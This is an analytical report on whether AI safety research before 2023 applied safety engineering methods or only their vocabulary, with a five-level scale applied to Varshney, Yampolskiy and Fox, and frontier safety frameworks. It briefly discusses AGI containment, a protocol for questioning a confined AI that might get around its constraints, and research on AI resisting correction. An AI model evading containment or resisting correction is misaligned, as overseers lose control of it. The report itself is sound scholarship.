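# Did AI Safety Use Safety Engineering's Methods before 2023?

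## The claim that AI safety borrowed words and not methods

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It became a named field in the 2010s. Safety engineering is a much older discipline. Its practitioners find, before an accident, how a technical system could cause harm, and they reduce and document that risk. They work on nuclear reactors, aircraft, missiles and medical devices.

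According to a common account of AI safety's history, researchers adopted engineers' words, such as "fail-safe" and "containment", but not their procedures until September 2023, when leading AI companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks. These policies tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of a developer's most advanced models. If the account is right, the field went for about a decade without tools that the US military had been writing into its contracts since the 1960s. But the account may be unfair, because it depends heavily on what counts as a method and whose work counts as AI safety.

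### Where safety engineering came from

The engineer Nancy Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) dates rigorous forms of safety engineering to the years after the Second World War. Nuclear power faced a public debate about its safety, airlines had to persuade a sceptical public to fly, chemical plants were growing and handling more lethal substances, and the US military was building ballistic missiles. These industries had different problems and developed different approaches to safety. Aircraft makers traced each hazard to particular components, gave every component a reliability target, and changed the design after each crash. Nuclear engineers relied on several independent barriers, so that an accident would require a disturbance, a failed protection system and a failed physical barrier at the same time.

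The missile programmes produced the approach most relevant here. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and the usual explanation was pilot error. Missiles had no pilots, yet four of 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one case, the designers had planned the silo's elevator to lift a fuelled missile to the surface but had not considered that it would have to lower the missile, still full of fuel, if it was not launched. The missile fell back into the silo. Learning from each accident in turn was expensive, and with nuclear warheads it was unacceptable.

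In 1962 the Air Force issued the first military specification for system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations, rather than of single components. The Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966 and issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in June 1969. NASA built a similar programme after the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) credit the discipline with significant reductions in accidents in aerospace and medical devices.

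Two of Leveson's principles are especially relevant to AI. First, a hazard (a state or source of danger that can lead to harm) need not involve a failure. Serious accidents have happened while every component met its specification. Second, hazard analysis has to start early, because engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions in the first phases of a project.

### The methods

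Each of the main methods ends in a document, and somebody uses that document to decide something.

| Method | What it takes in | Document it produces | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of the system and its setting | A list of hazards with their causes, effects and controls | Which hazards to design out and which to control |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | The parts of a system or the steps of a process | A scored table of the ways each can fail | Which failures to deal with first |
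| Fault tree | One unwanted event | A diagram of the combinations of causes that would produce it | Where to add a barrier or a backup |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The losses to avoid, and a model of who or what controls what | A list of unsafe control actions and of safety requirements | What constraints to put on the design, the operators and the organisation |
| Assurance case (a safety case when the property is safety) | A claim about a system in a stated setting, and evidence for it | A structured argument | Whether to put the system into service |
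| Risk register | Risks from any source | A maintained list with a rating, an owner and a response for each | Who has to act on which risk |
| Audit | A system, its records and a standard | A report of departures from the standard | Whether to approve, correct or withdraw |
| Incident reporting | Accounts of accidents and near misses | An investigation report or a database | What to change to prevent a repeat |
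| Red-teaming | A working system, and people or programs acting as its adversaries | A record of the harmful behaviour they found | What to repair before release |

Most of these methods are old. Leveson links the first fault trees to complex programmes such as Minuteman, while *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces safety engineering frameworks to the 1940s and names fault trees and FMEA as the early ones. On either dating, both methods were about half a century old when AI safety became a field. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) reports that safety cases have been used for six decades in sectors such as nuclear power, defence and the car industry. STPA is newer, since it rests on an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Red-teaming is a borderline case because it comes from military and security practice, which usually aims to protect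 a system from hostile outsiders, whereas safety engineers mostly try to protect the outside world from the system.

### The language

Safety engineering's terms are easy to find in AI safety writing before 2023, often in the titles. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* in 2013. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to build a container in which developers could safely test such a system. Lukas Gloor argued in the same year for "fail-safe" measures, meaning work to make the outcome less terrible if attempts to control an advanced AI go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, framed its research agenda around "accidents"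 in machine learning.

The complaint is that AI safety researchers used these words without doing the analysis that engineering requires with them. To make a system "fail-safe", for example, engineers have to work out which state is safe for that system, which is part of hazard analysis. Leveson notes that the nuclear and aviation industries have different fail-safe states, because operators of a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, while the crew of an aircraft in flight often cannot. "Defence in depth" also requires analysis. The very low accident probabilities that nuclear engineers calculate depend on the barriers failing independently, and engineers justify that assumption by pointing to the different physical principles behind each barrier. Leveson adds that the assumption no longer holds once software replaces the physical devices. A researcher who recommends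 several layers of safeguards for an AI system without asking whether one cause could defeat them all has used the term without checking the assumption it depends on.

### The claim in premises

Several researchers have made versions of this claim. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe wrote in January 2022 that the lessons of system safety "have yet to be absorbed" in either the AI literature or policy proposals, and he faulted *Concrete Problems* for concentrating on the technical internals of the AI component. Two years later, Rismani and colleagues still found the AI community slow to adopt the practices of safety engineering. Khlaaf and West (2025) make the harshest version of the claim in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms such as "safety case"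 and "red-teaming" and redefining them so that they no longer provide real assurance. Their paper is about the recent push to put AI into military systems, however, and is not a history of the years before 2023.

In its strongest form, the claim about those years has three premises.

- P1: The field used the language of safety engineering.
- P2: The field did not carry out the methods that belong to that language.
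- P3: The methods were available, and the field could have applied them.

P1 and P2 imply that AI safety researchers used safety engineering's words but not its methods. P3 is needed to make this a criticism, because without it the researchers might have had nothing to analyse yet.

P1 is hardly disputed, and P2 has some direct support from the end of the period. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and collected their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers described existing processes for managing these risks as disjointed and inconsistent, and they could find no earlier study of what machine-learning practitioners thought of using FMEA to manage them. This is fairly good evidence that the methods were not routine in industry. It is weaker evidence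 about the people who wrote about containment and superintelligence, because the researchers did not set out to interview them.

### Where the claim is open to attack

Critics can challenge P2 in three ways, most directly by producing counterexamples. If P2 means that nobody in the field ever carried out a hazard analysis, a single case counts against it. Candidates include a 2016 fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence and a 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. The lead author of the Codex analysis was Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who later wrote of "safety revisionism". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, held that work on AI risk had borrowed heavily from both the techniques and the terminology of safety engineering and cybersecurity, and had often applied the techniques wrongly. That is a different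 fault from not borrowing them, so a defender of P2 would have to weaken it to something like the claim that the field used these methods "rarely, and seldom well", which is more plausible but much harder to test.

A second objection to P2 draws on a wider group of researchers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists 13 works that connect AI safety to safety engineering, nine of them from before 2023. Some of the nine are by people worried about catastrophe from advanced AI, such as Yampolskiy and Fox. Others are by researchers who audit deployed algorithms for discrimination and similar harms, or by engineers who certify safety-critical software. The work of these auditors and certifiers counts against P2 only if "AI safety" includes them, and many of them would have said in 2020 that it did not.

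The last objection to the claim relies on a looser definition of "method", under which the field was doing safety engineering all along under other names. One example, from *What Is AI Safety?*, is research on reward misspecification, where a system learns to maximise a score that fails to capture what its designers wanted. Such research can pass for hazard identification. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) goes further and presents AI safety research as an "organic evolution" of traditional technological safety research, because it emphasises testing and improving existing techniques. This seems too generous, since nearly every applied science tests things and improves them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that continuity with safety engineering is an empty idea unless that discipline has distinctive methods and AI researchers can be seen applying them. By that standard, discovering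 a way in which a learning system goes wrong is useful for a hazard analysis, but it is not yet a procedure for listing a particular system's hazards, causes and controls.

The timing explanation disputes P3 but not P2. Perhaps the field did not use the methods because they did not fit, or because it had no suitable system to use them on. Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees fit poorly because engineers designed them for hardware whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, while software fails systematically, through its design, and failure rates for parts will not reveal design errors. She adds that a hazard analysis needs a description of where and how people will use the system, and a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that assessing its risks becomes intractable. Dobbe, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), observes that safety practices for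 new technologies have often taken many decades to mature, and finds it unsurprising that the AI world has not yet broadly adopted them.

More of P3 survives this than one might expect. Khlaaf still recommended building on system-level frameworks in the line of MIL-STD-882 and narrowing the analysis to a stated range of operating conditions. Rismani and colleagues ran STPA on three real AI applications, including a warning system for sepsis in premature infants and a learning algorithm for insulin injection, and found that its concepts and steps carried over with targeted adaptations. Novelty is also a weak reason to avoid system safety in particular, since on Leveson's account the approach suited missiles and spacecraft because their technology was unproven and engineers had limited means of testing it. But all of these examples involve a specific system that somebody was building. P3 is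 much harder to defend for an imagined superintelligence with no design to inspect.

### Why the line is 2023

The end of the period can be dated from the developers' own publications. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced a first version of its framework, which the company aimed to implement fully by early 2025.

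These documents make a natural boundary because they connect an assessment to a decision. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's set capability thresholds, with tests meant to give warning before a model reached them and a plan of safeguards to apply when it came close. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the scaling of its models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The word "containment" also appears in Anthropic's policy, now with a list of measures: restricted access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a programme to detect insider threats, and secure storage. Anthropic likened the policy to pre-market testing in the car and aviation industries.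 Whether or not that comparison is deserved, after September 2023 it was no longer true that the large developers had only the vocabulary of safety engineering.

That would suggest September 2023 as the cut-off, but the start of the year is preferable because 2023 was already a year of transition. In July, for instance, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Anthropic acknowledged that its new policy overlapped with them considerably. An analysis from that summer might owe more to the approaching frameworks than to what the field had been doing on its own. Publications from early 2023 are still useful as evidence about the preceding years, especially Khlaaf's report of 7 March, because she was describing borrowings that other people had already made.

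## How to tell a borrowed method from a borrowed metaphor

According to P2, AI safety researchers did not carry out the methods that belong to their borrowed vocabulary. Testing that claim requires a way to recognise a method, because the same word can be used with or without one. When a researcher writes that an AI system needs "containment", the word may be only a metaphor that calls up the concrete dome of a nuclear reactor and the expectation that something solid stands between the danger and the public. The researcher has borrowed a method if the word refers to work in which somebody listed the routes by which the system could affect the outside world and checked each one.

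A metaphor such as the dome can be useful because it may prompt someone to ask what the wall would consist of in software, but it will not reveal that a particular wall has a hole in it.

### Three tests

Borrowing a method means borrowing a procedure, and three tests help to identify a procedure. First, another team could repeat it on the same system, even if their scores differed somewhat. Second, it leaves a document that lets people who were not there see what the analysts considered. Third, it could produce an unwelcome finding, such as that a part the company has already ordered is the one most likely to cause a death.

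The possibility of an unwelcome answer matters most. A general call for defence in depth cannot come out against any particular system, since it examines none. The test concerns the procedure and not the mood of the people using it: a team may hope for good news, so long as there is a place to write down the bad. (Red-teaming is awkward for a different reason. It produces bad news readily, but the results depend so much on who does the attacking that another team may not be able to repeat them.)

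### Five levels of borrowing

The scale below applies these tests. It is new to this report and is not an established standard in either field. The running example is an imaginary model that decides which hospital patients a doctor should see first.

| Level | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vocabulary | Use an engineering term | They write that the model must be "fail-safe" |
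| 2. Design principle | Recommend or build a feature that follows an engineering principle | The model passes uncertain cases to a nurse |
| 3. Method proposed or illustrated | Describe an analysis, or try it on an invented or simplified system | They propose FMEA for such models and fill in a few sample rows |
| 4. Method carried out on a real system | Complete the analysis for a system that somebody is building or using | They write a full FMEA of one hospital's model |
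| 5. Method whose result binds a decision | Complete it under a rule that somebody must act on the result | The hospital may not switch the model on while any failure scores above a set limit |

Level 1 is metaphor, levels 3 to 5 involve a method, and level 2, borrowing a principle, lies between them. In *Handbook of Safety Principles*, Möller, Hansson and colleagues (2018) hold that principles for action, such as fail-safe design and safety barriers, matter much more in safety engineering than in most other disciplines. A researcher who adopts such a principle has borrowed more than a metaphor, because it helps a designer decide what to build. However, it does not show what is wrong with a system that already exists.

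P2 is a claim about levels 4 and 5, so no number of papers at level 3 would refute it, although many would make the field look less indifferent. The details of a case therefore matter. The X-Risk Sheets of 2022 are a questionnaire about how a research project affects catastrophic risk. Whether they rise above level 3 depends on who filled them in and for which projects.

The scale leaves out independent checking, which is a separate question. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role, but all three missed the danger. The review recommended bringing such work in-house and giving the people who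 operated and maintained the aircraft a major part in it. An internal analysis can be a real one, but an outside check makes an analysis easier to believe, so it is worth noting whether there was one.

### The same table before and after a launch

Suppose two companies each build a model to answer patients' questions about medicines, and a team at each company writes a hazard table. The two tables are identical. Both teams record that the model sometimes gives an adult dose for a child and that no control exists yet. The first team finishes a month before its company decides whether to launch, and the second finishes a month after its company has decided.

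Both tables pass the three tests, and a reader who had only the tables could not tell them apart, but only the first could have stopped a launch. Even so, the first team's work is at level 4, like the second team's, if the company had already fixed the launch date and nobody with authority had to read the table. The late table could reach level 5 if a later decision depended on it, such as whether to withdraw the product or offer it to more patients. The date of a table shows which decisions the analysis could have affected. Evidence that it did affect one has to come from outside the table, such as minutes, design changes or a postponed release. The same applies to published analyses such as OpenAI's hazard table for Codex.

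A further weakness of late analysis is that a team working after a launch is tempted to assume the system is safe because it has worked so far. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blamed the failure of the Nimrod safety case on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he endorsed the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that it is counter-productive to "reverse engineer" the safety case that the developers should have written. For an old system, they preferred to look for hazards whose controls were inadequate now. The second team would do better to work on the child's dose than to reconstruct reasons why the launch had been acceptable.

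### Varshney's four strategies

A harder case for the scale is Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, started from the way machine learning normally works. A developer looks for the model $h$ with the lowest risk,

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)],$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the true answer and $L$ a measure of how far the model's prediction is from it. In practice the developer minimises the average of $L$ over a set of training examples. Varshney objected that this ignores epistemic uncertainty, meaning what nobody knows about the situations the model will face. The training examples may come from a different population, for instance, or contain hardly any cases of a certain kind. He defined safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harm.

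He then took four strategies from *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning. That paper had sorted 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four categories.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as in an airship built without hydrogen. Varshney's equivalent is to require models that people can read and to drop input features that have no causal link to the outcome. The parallel is only partial, because removing hydrogen makes a hydrogen fire impossible, while making a model readable only gives people a chance to notice a bad rule.

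Safety reserves allow for loads beyond the expected ones. An engineer's safety factor is the greatest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the load it was meant for. In Varshney's version the developer chooses $h$ so as to limit

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever is unknown and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew it. Both calculations prepare for bad conditions, but the ratios run in opposite directions. The engineer's ratio measures spare strength and should be large. Varshney's measures how far the model falls short of the best possible one and should be small, so nothing in it is really a reserve. He also treated fairness as a kind of safety factor, by dividing the harm to a protected group by the harm to everyone else. The 2016 paper set a minimum of 4/5 for this ratio, which would not have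 prevented the protected group's harm from rising. In the follow-up, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, used a maximum of 5/4 instead. A formula can at least be wrong in a way that somebody can correct.

Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it fails, like a train with a dead man's switch. A close counterpart in machine learning is a model with a "reject option", which declines to make a prediction when it is unsure and leaves the decision to a person. Varshney also worked out where this would fail, which is the sort of question a hazard analyst would ask about a component. Such models typically treat a case as uncertain when it lies near the boundary between two answers, but where there is almost no training data, the distance to that boundary means very little. He therefore recommended always sending rare combinations of features to a person.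 Varshney and Alemzadeh added that a person cannot step in when decisions take milliseconds.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney suggested building interfaces that guide non-specialists through setting up a model, and publishing code and data so that outsiders could audit them. An audit is a method, but he didn't describe the steps for carrying one out.

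The mapping is therefore a translation, careful in places, and the paper belongs at level 2. None of the four parts provides a way to derive a list of hazards from a description of a system. The closest is Varshney's division of applications into Type A, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors do serious harm and uncertainty is high, and Type B, such as video compression and the ranking of news stories. Another person could repeat that sorting, but it doesn't identify the hazards of any particular application. Varshney described the strategies as "far from fully developed".

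### From the mapping to real systems

Varshney and Alemzadeh then applied the strategies to working projects. One model predicted which IBM employees would resign in the next six months. Because the team had insisted on readable decision rules, it noticed that some relied on contracts that tied employees to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company, a past pattern that would not hold in future. The team also had a person handle unusual cases, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion. In another project, on loans for solar panels in rural India, applicants' surnames made predictions slightly more accurate but indicated religion and caste, so using them made decisions less fair.

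These were unwelcome findings about real systems, more than the first paper offered. But the researchers came across them by following good principles and did not report a set procedure for finding the rest, so the paper is still at level 2, near its upper edge. It also describes an earlier study by Alemzadeh, Leveson and others, which analyzed 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about accidents with surgical robots. That study applied a safety method to real systems and showed which incidents did the most harm. However, surgeons operated those robots by hand, so the study was preparation for work on machine learning.

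*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) applied Varshney's mapping to the self-driving car industry, which already had binding methods. The standard ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers identify hazards for the whole vehicle, set safety goals in response, and derive hardware and software requirements from those goals. A second standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise without an electronic fault, such as when the car misreads its surroundings or a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. If the analysis shows unacceptable risk, the developers have to modify the function, which is level 5.

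Mohseni and colleagues explained these analyses but did not perform one. They matched machine-learning techniques to Varshney's strategies, except for inherently safe design, which they considered still far off. For safe fail, they described a network they had trained to predict when the network steering the car was about to make an error. They defined a model's safety margin as the difference between its performance on training data and its performance on the road. This repeats the inversion in Varshney's formula, since a larger gap does not make a model safer the way a larger margin makes a bridge safer. They also cited an assessment in which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found that about 40 per cent of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to machine learning. That finding lends some support to the timing explanation, though it rules out fewer than half of the methods.

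A later survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), came closer to a procedure. It reviewed some 300 papers, sorted the techniques under three strategies, and suggested that designers use the result as a "safety checklist". Two teams applying it to the same model might both find that the model had no way to detect its own errors in use. But the checklist shows which techniques are present, and a car could have all of them and still have a serious uncontrolled hazard. The survey also covers only the machine-learning component, not the whole system. The first paper is at level 2, and the survey is at the bottom of level 3.

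### A paper with the discipline's name in its title

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, online 2012, print 2013) is the early work on advanced AI that one would most expect to have borrowed the methods. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", to supplement philosophical debate about machine ethics. They argued mainly that constraints on a superintelligent system would fail because it could find ways around them, so safety had to come from the goals its designers gave it. This resembles inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. Yampolskiy likewise told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in an interview that the main difference between machine ethics and AI safety engineering lay in how people design the system.

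The paper contains two procedures. One is a protocol for questioning a confined AI. A question counts as safe if the possible answers are fixed in advance and a human could verify the answer without the AI's help. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask which to try first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but the AI could not use it to introduce a design of its own. Experts would review each question beforehand, although Yampolskiy and Fox conceded that this review could not guarantee safety against an AI more intelligent than the experts.

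The other procedure is a review board for AI research, modeled on the boards that approve medical studies. Its members would decide whether a project was narrow or might lead to general intelligence, and in the second case could impose anything from supervision to a complete ban. Such a board could reach unwelcome decisions and make them binding. But it comes from research ethics, and the questioning protocol comes from computer security. The paper does not mention hazard analysis, fault trees, FMEA or safety cases. The "trained AI safety engineers" who would review the questions would need to know the AI's design, its confinement and current work in machine ethics, but Yampolskiy and Fox did not ask that they know any safety engineering.

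The paper's standard of success also differs from the engineers'. Its "grand challenge" was a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement, ideally with a proof at each step, though it admitted that a theorem in logic might make such proofs impossible. McDermid and Kelly assumed instead that no system is absolutely safe, and wanted safety cases to argue only that the risks are under control. A scored table of failures can help with that argument, but it is of little use to someone who needs a proof. The paper reaches level 2 because of its argument about goals, while its title is level 1.

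A small piece of evidence suggests that its readers were in a similar position. When MIRI's introduction to the subject, *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, appeared on an online forum, a note at the top warned regular readers that probably only the discussion of verification and validation would be new to them. (These are engineers' ways of checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need.)

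### Is it only a matter of degree?

Safety engineers do not always draw the line where this scale does. Möller and Hansson also call their 24 principles "practices" and "methods", with some justification. An engineer who applies a safety factor to a crane's cable does a calculation that a colleague could repeat, writes it down, and may find that the cable is too thin. Used this way, the principle passes all three tests. Varshney's formula could have passed them too, if a hospital had specified the range of unknowns for one of its models, calculated the ratio and refused to use the model above a certain value. An idea's level on the scale therefore depends on what people did with it.

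The line between a borrowed method and a borrowed metaphor is blurry, so cases near it, such as the IBM project and the checklist, are hard to classify. But calling for a "fail-safe" superintelligence is still clearly different from doing a hazard analysis of a car.

### Paperwork in other industries

A more uncomfortable objection is that much routine practice in established industries would fail a strict test. The best evidence concerns safety cases, such as the one for the Nimrod aircraft, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave recalled that the responsible officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, that very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed, and that 40 per cent of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated. Those risks included the fatal one, that fuel could leak onto pipes at 400 degrees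 in a bay with no fire suppression.

He called this "paper safety" and found it in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, or in some cases their secretaries, wrote long documents to satisfy a regulation. Auditors looked at process rather than substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about the railways. Sujan and colleagues (2016, *Safety Science*) also report criticism of a "tick-box" approach and cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

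Replying to a paper in which Leveson criticised safety cases, Wilkinson insisted that complying with the requirements was "not a cheap and easy exercise" and made companies take much more responsibility. But the Nimrod safety case was not cheap either, so expense is little evidence that a safety case is sound. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, though he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe. In December 2009, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including a new approach to safety cases.

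The objection shows that it would be unfair to hold AI research before 2023 to the standard of an ideal aircraft industry that never existed. But a method still differs from a metaphor, even when the method is applied badly. Haddon-Cave could say that 40 per cent of the Nimrod's risks remained open because the team had followed a procedure that recorded open risks and had left a document he could check. A call for "containment" produces no such record. The same leniency should apply to both fields, so a hasty or self-serving hazard analysis of a real AI system still belongs at level 4, just as the Nimrod's safety case was still a safety case, though a bad one.

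## Who counts as "AI safety"

Whether P2 is true depends on who belonged to "the field". *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) lists ten papers from 2021 alone that applied STPA to systems with a machine-learning component, such as cars, ships and robots. If that work counts as AI safety, P2 is false in its absolute form. Otherwise, the papers show only that the methods were available, which is P3.

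### Five groups with a claim to the name

At least five groups worked on preventing harm from AI between 2016 and 2022. The alignment community tries to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intended, mostly because its members fear a catastrophe or human extinction. Robustness researchers study why machine-learning models fail on unusual or deliberately manipulated inputs. The assurance community consists of safety engineers and computer scientists who certify safety-critical systems, including systems that learn, or argue for their safety. The accountability community comes from AI ethics, fairness and auditing, and works on harms from systems already in use. Policy and product-safety staff at AI companies decide who may use a model and for what.

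| Group | Where its work appeared | Typical output | Relation to safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment community | Online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, preprints, some machine-learning conferences | Arguments about future systems, research agendas, experiments with small learning agents | Shared vocabulary and some design principles |
| Robustness researchers | Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Attacks on models, defences, benchmarks | Closer to computer security and reliability testing |
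| Assurance community | SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and its workshops; standards committees | Hazard analyses, assurance cases, standards | Part of the discipline |
| Accountability community | Conferences such as FAccT and AIES | Audits, studies of bias, documentation for data and models | Uses audits, which safety engineers also use |
| Company policy and product-safety staff | Internal documents, company posts, papers that accompany a release | Usage rules, monitoring for abuse, advice on releases | Differs between companies |

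The groups overlap. Xiaowei Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, co-wrote the STPA survey and co-organised workshops where alignment researchers presented their work.

Robustness researchers are hard to place because they have a procedure. Before testing a model against an attacker, they write a "threat model", which, as *What Is AI Safety?* explains, sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Another team can repeat the test, and the model can fail it. But the procedure comes from computer security and covers attacks on one component, while a hazard analyst also has to consider accidents that nobody intended. Some of these researchers also used engineers' language. AAAI's *Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems* (2018), the call for a workshop at a large AI conference, asked for papers on dependability and quality assurance, and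 noted that a self-driving car may need a different level of trust from a system that recommends investments.

The company staff were few and published little, but they matter a great deal to the verdict. An academic can analyse a company's product from outside, but the release will depend on the result only if the company or a regulator decides that it should. Level 5 was therefore open to company staff and engineers in regulated industries, but hardly to anyone writing on LessWrong. Much of the company staff's work stayed inside the company, so it is difficult to know what they did. The interviews by Rismani and colleagues are some of the best evidence, though they cover only social and ethical risks.

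### How the name changed hands

The phrase "AI safety" predates most of this work. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed their "AI Safety Engineering" in 2012 with superintelligence in mind.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a 2026 essay, gives an insider's account of the later history. Its author belongs to the community that worries about extinction from AI and was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The author's 2021 doctoral thesis described "AI safety" as, until recently, "the most commonly used term for technical work on reducing AI x-risk" (existential risk). On this account, the name in practice mostly meant work against extinction. But the essay says the name was adopted in about 2015 to make that work respectable by giving it a wider label, which would also cover keeping self-driving cars from crashing. It gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the example.

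This is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives, a decade later, but it fits what others wrote at the time. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016), Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, used "safety" for the widest of three problems and "alignment" for the narrowest. So even within the community, "safety" could have a broad official meaning while people used it narrowly.

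This breadth then became inconvenient, and the community looked for a more exact name. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, adopted "AI alignment" in 2015. The term took off in 2018 with a popular newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum in July. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, instead calls its subject "AI existential safety" and defines it by risks comparable to human extinction or worse. The 2026 essay reports that "AI safety" is again used as shorthand for existential safety. A researcher recently described their work to the essay's author as just alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said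 the reverse five years earlier.

Meanwhile, the alignment community was gaining institutions. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, records the launch of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley. Engineers who had spent their careers on safety-critical software noticed that a new group was using the word "safety". In November 2018 a member of a mailing list for system-safety specialists recommended the website of a researcher in "AI safety". Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, replied that the term "may or may not have anything to do with safety as we conceive it". To illustrate this, he quoted a list of short-term problems that included data poisoning, uninterpretable models and bias.

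This history makes it hard for the alignment community to dismiss the comparison with engineering as irrelevant. If the community took a broad name partly because it covered self-driving cars, critics may reasonably ask about the car industry's methods. But a name that people chose for its respectability is weak evidence of what they could do.

### Two arguments for a wider definition

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue against defining AI safety by existential risk. They say this definition may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. It may also lead the public to think the field deals only with extinction scenarios, and people who reject those scenarios may then resist safety measures as well.

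They reviewed the literature to show that the field is wider. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through the references, and kept the 383 that met their criteria, one of which was that the paper stated a need for safe AI algorithms. The search closed on 1 November 2023, so the sample covers almost exactly the period before the frameworks. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example in classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI resisting correction.

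The review shows that a large peer-reviewed literature on making AI systems reliable existed before the frameworks. It is weaker evidence about who belonged to the field, because a search for "robust" will find papers about noise and outliers whether or not their writers thought they were doing AI safety. The sample also leaves out the forums and most preprints, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and the alignment community published there. They argue for continuity with engineering by pointing to resemblances, such as the one between control theory and research on controlling agents under constraints, but these reach level 2 at most.

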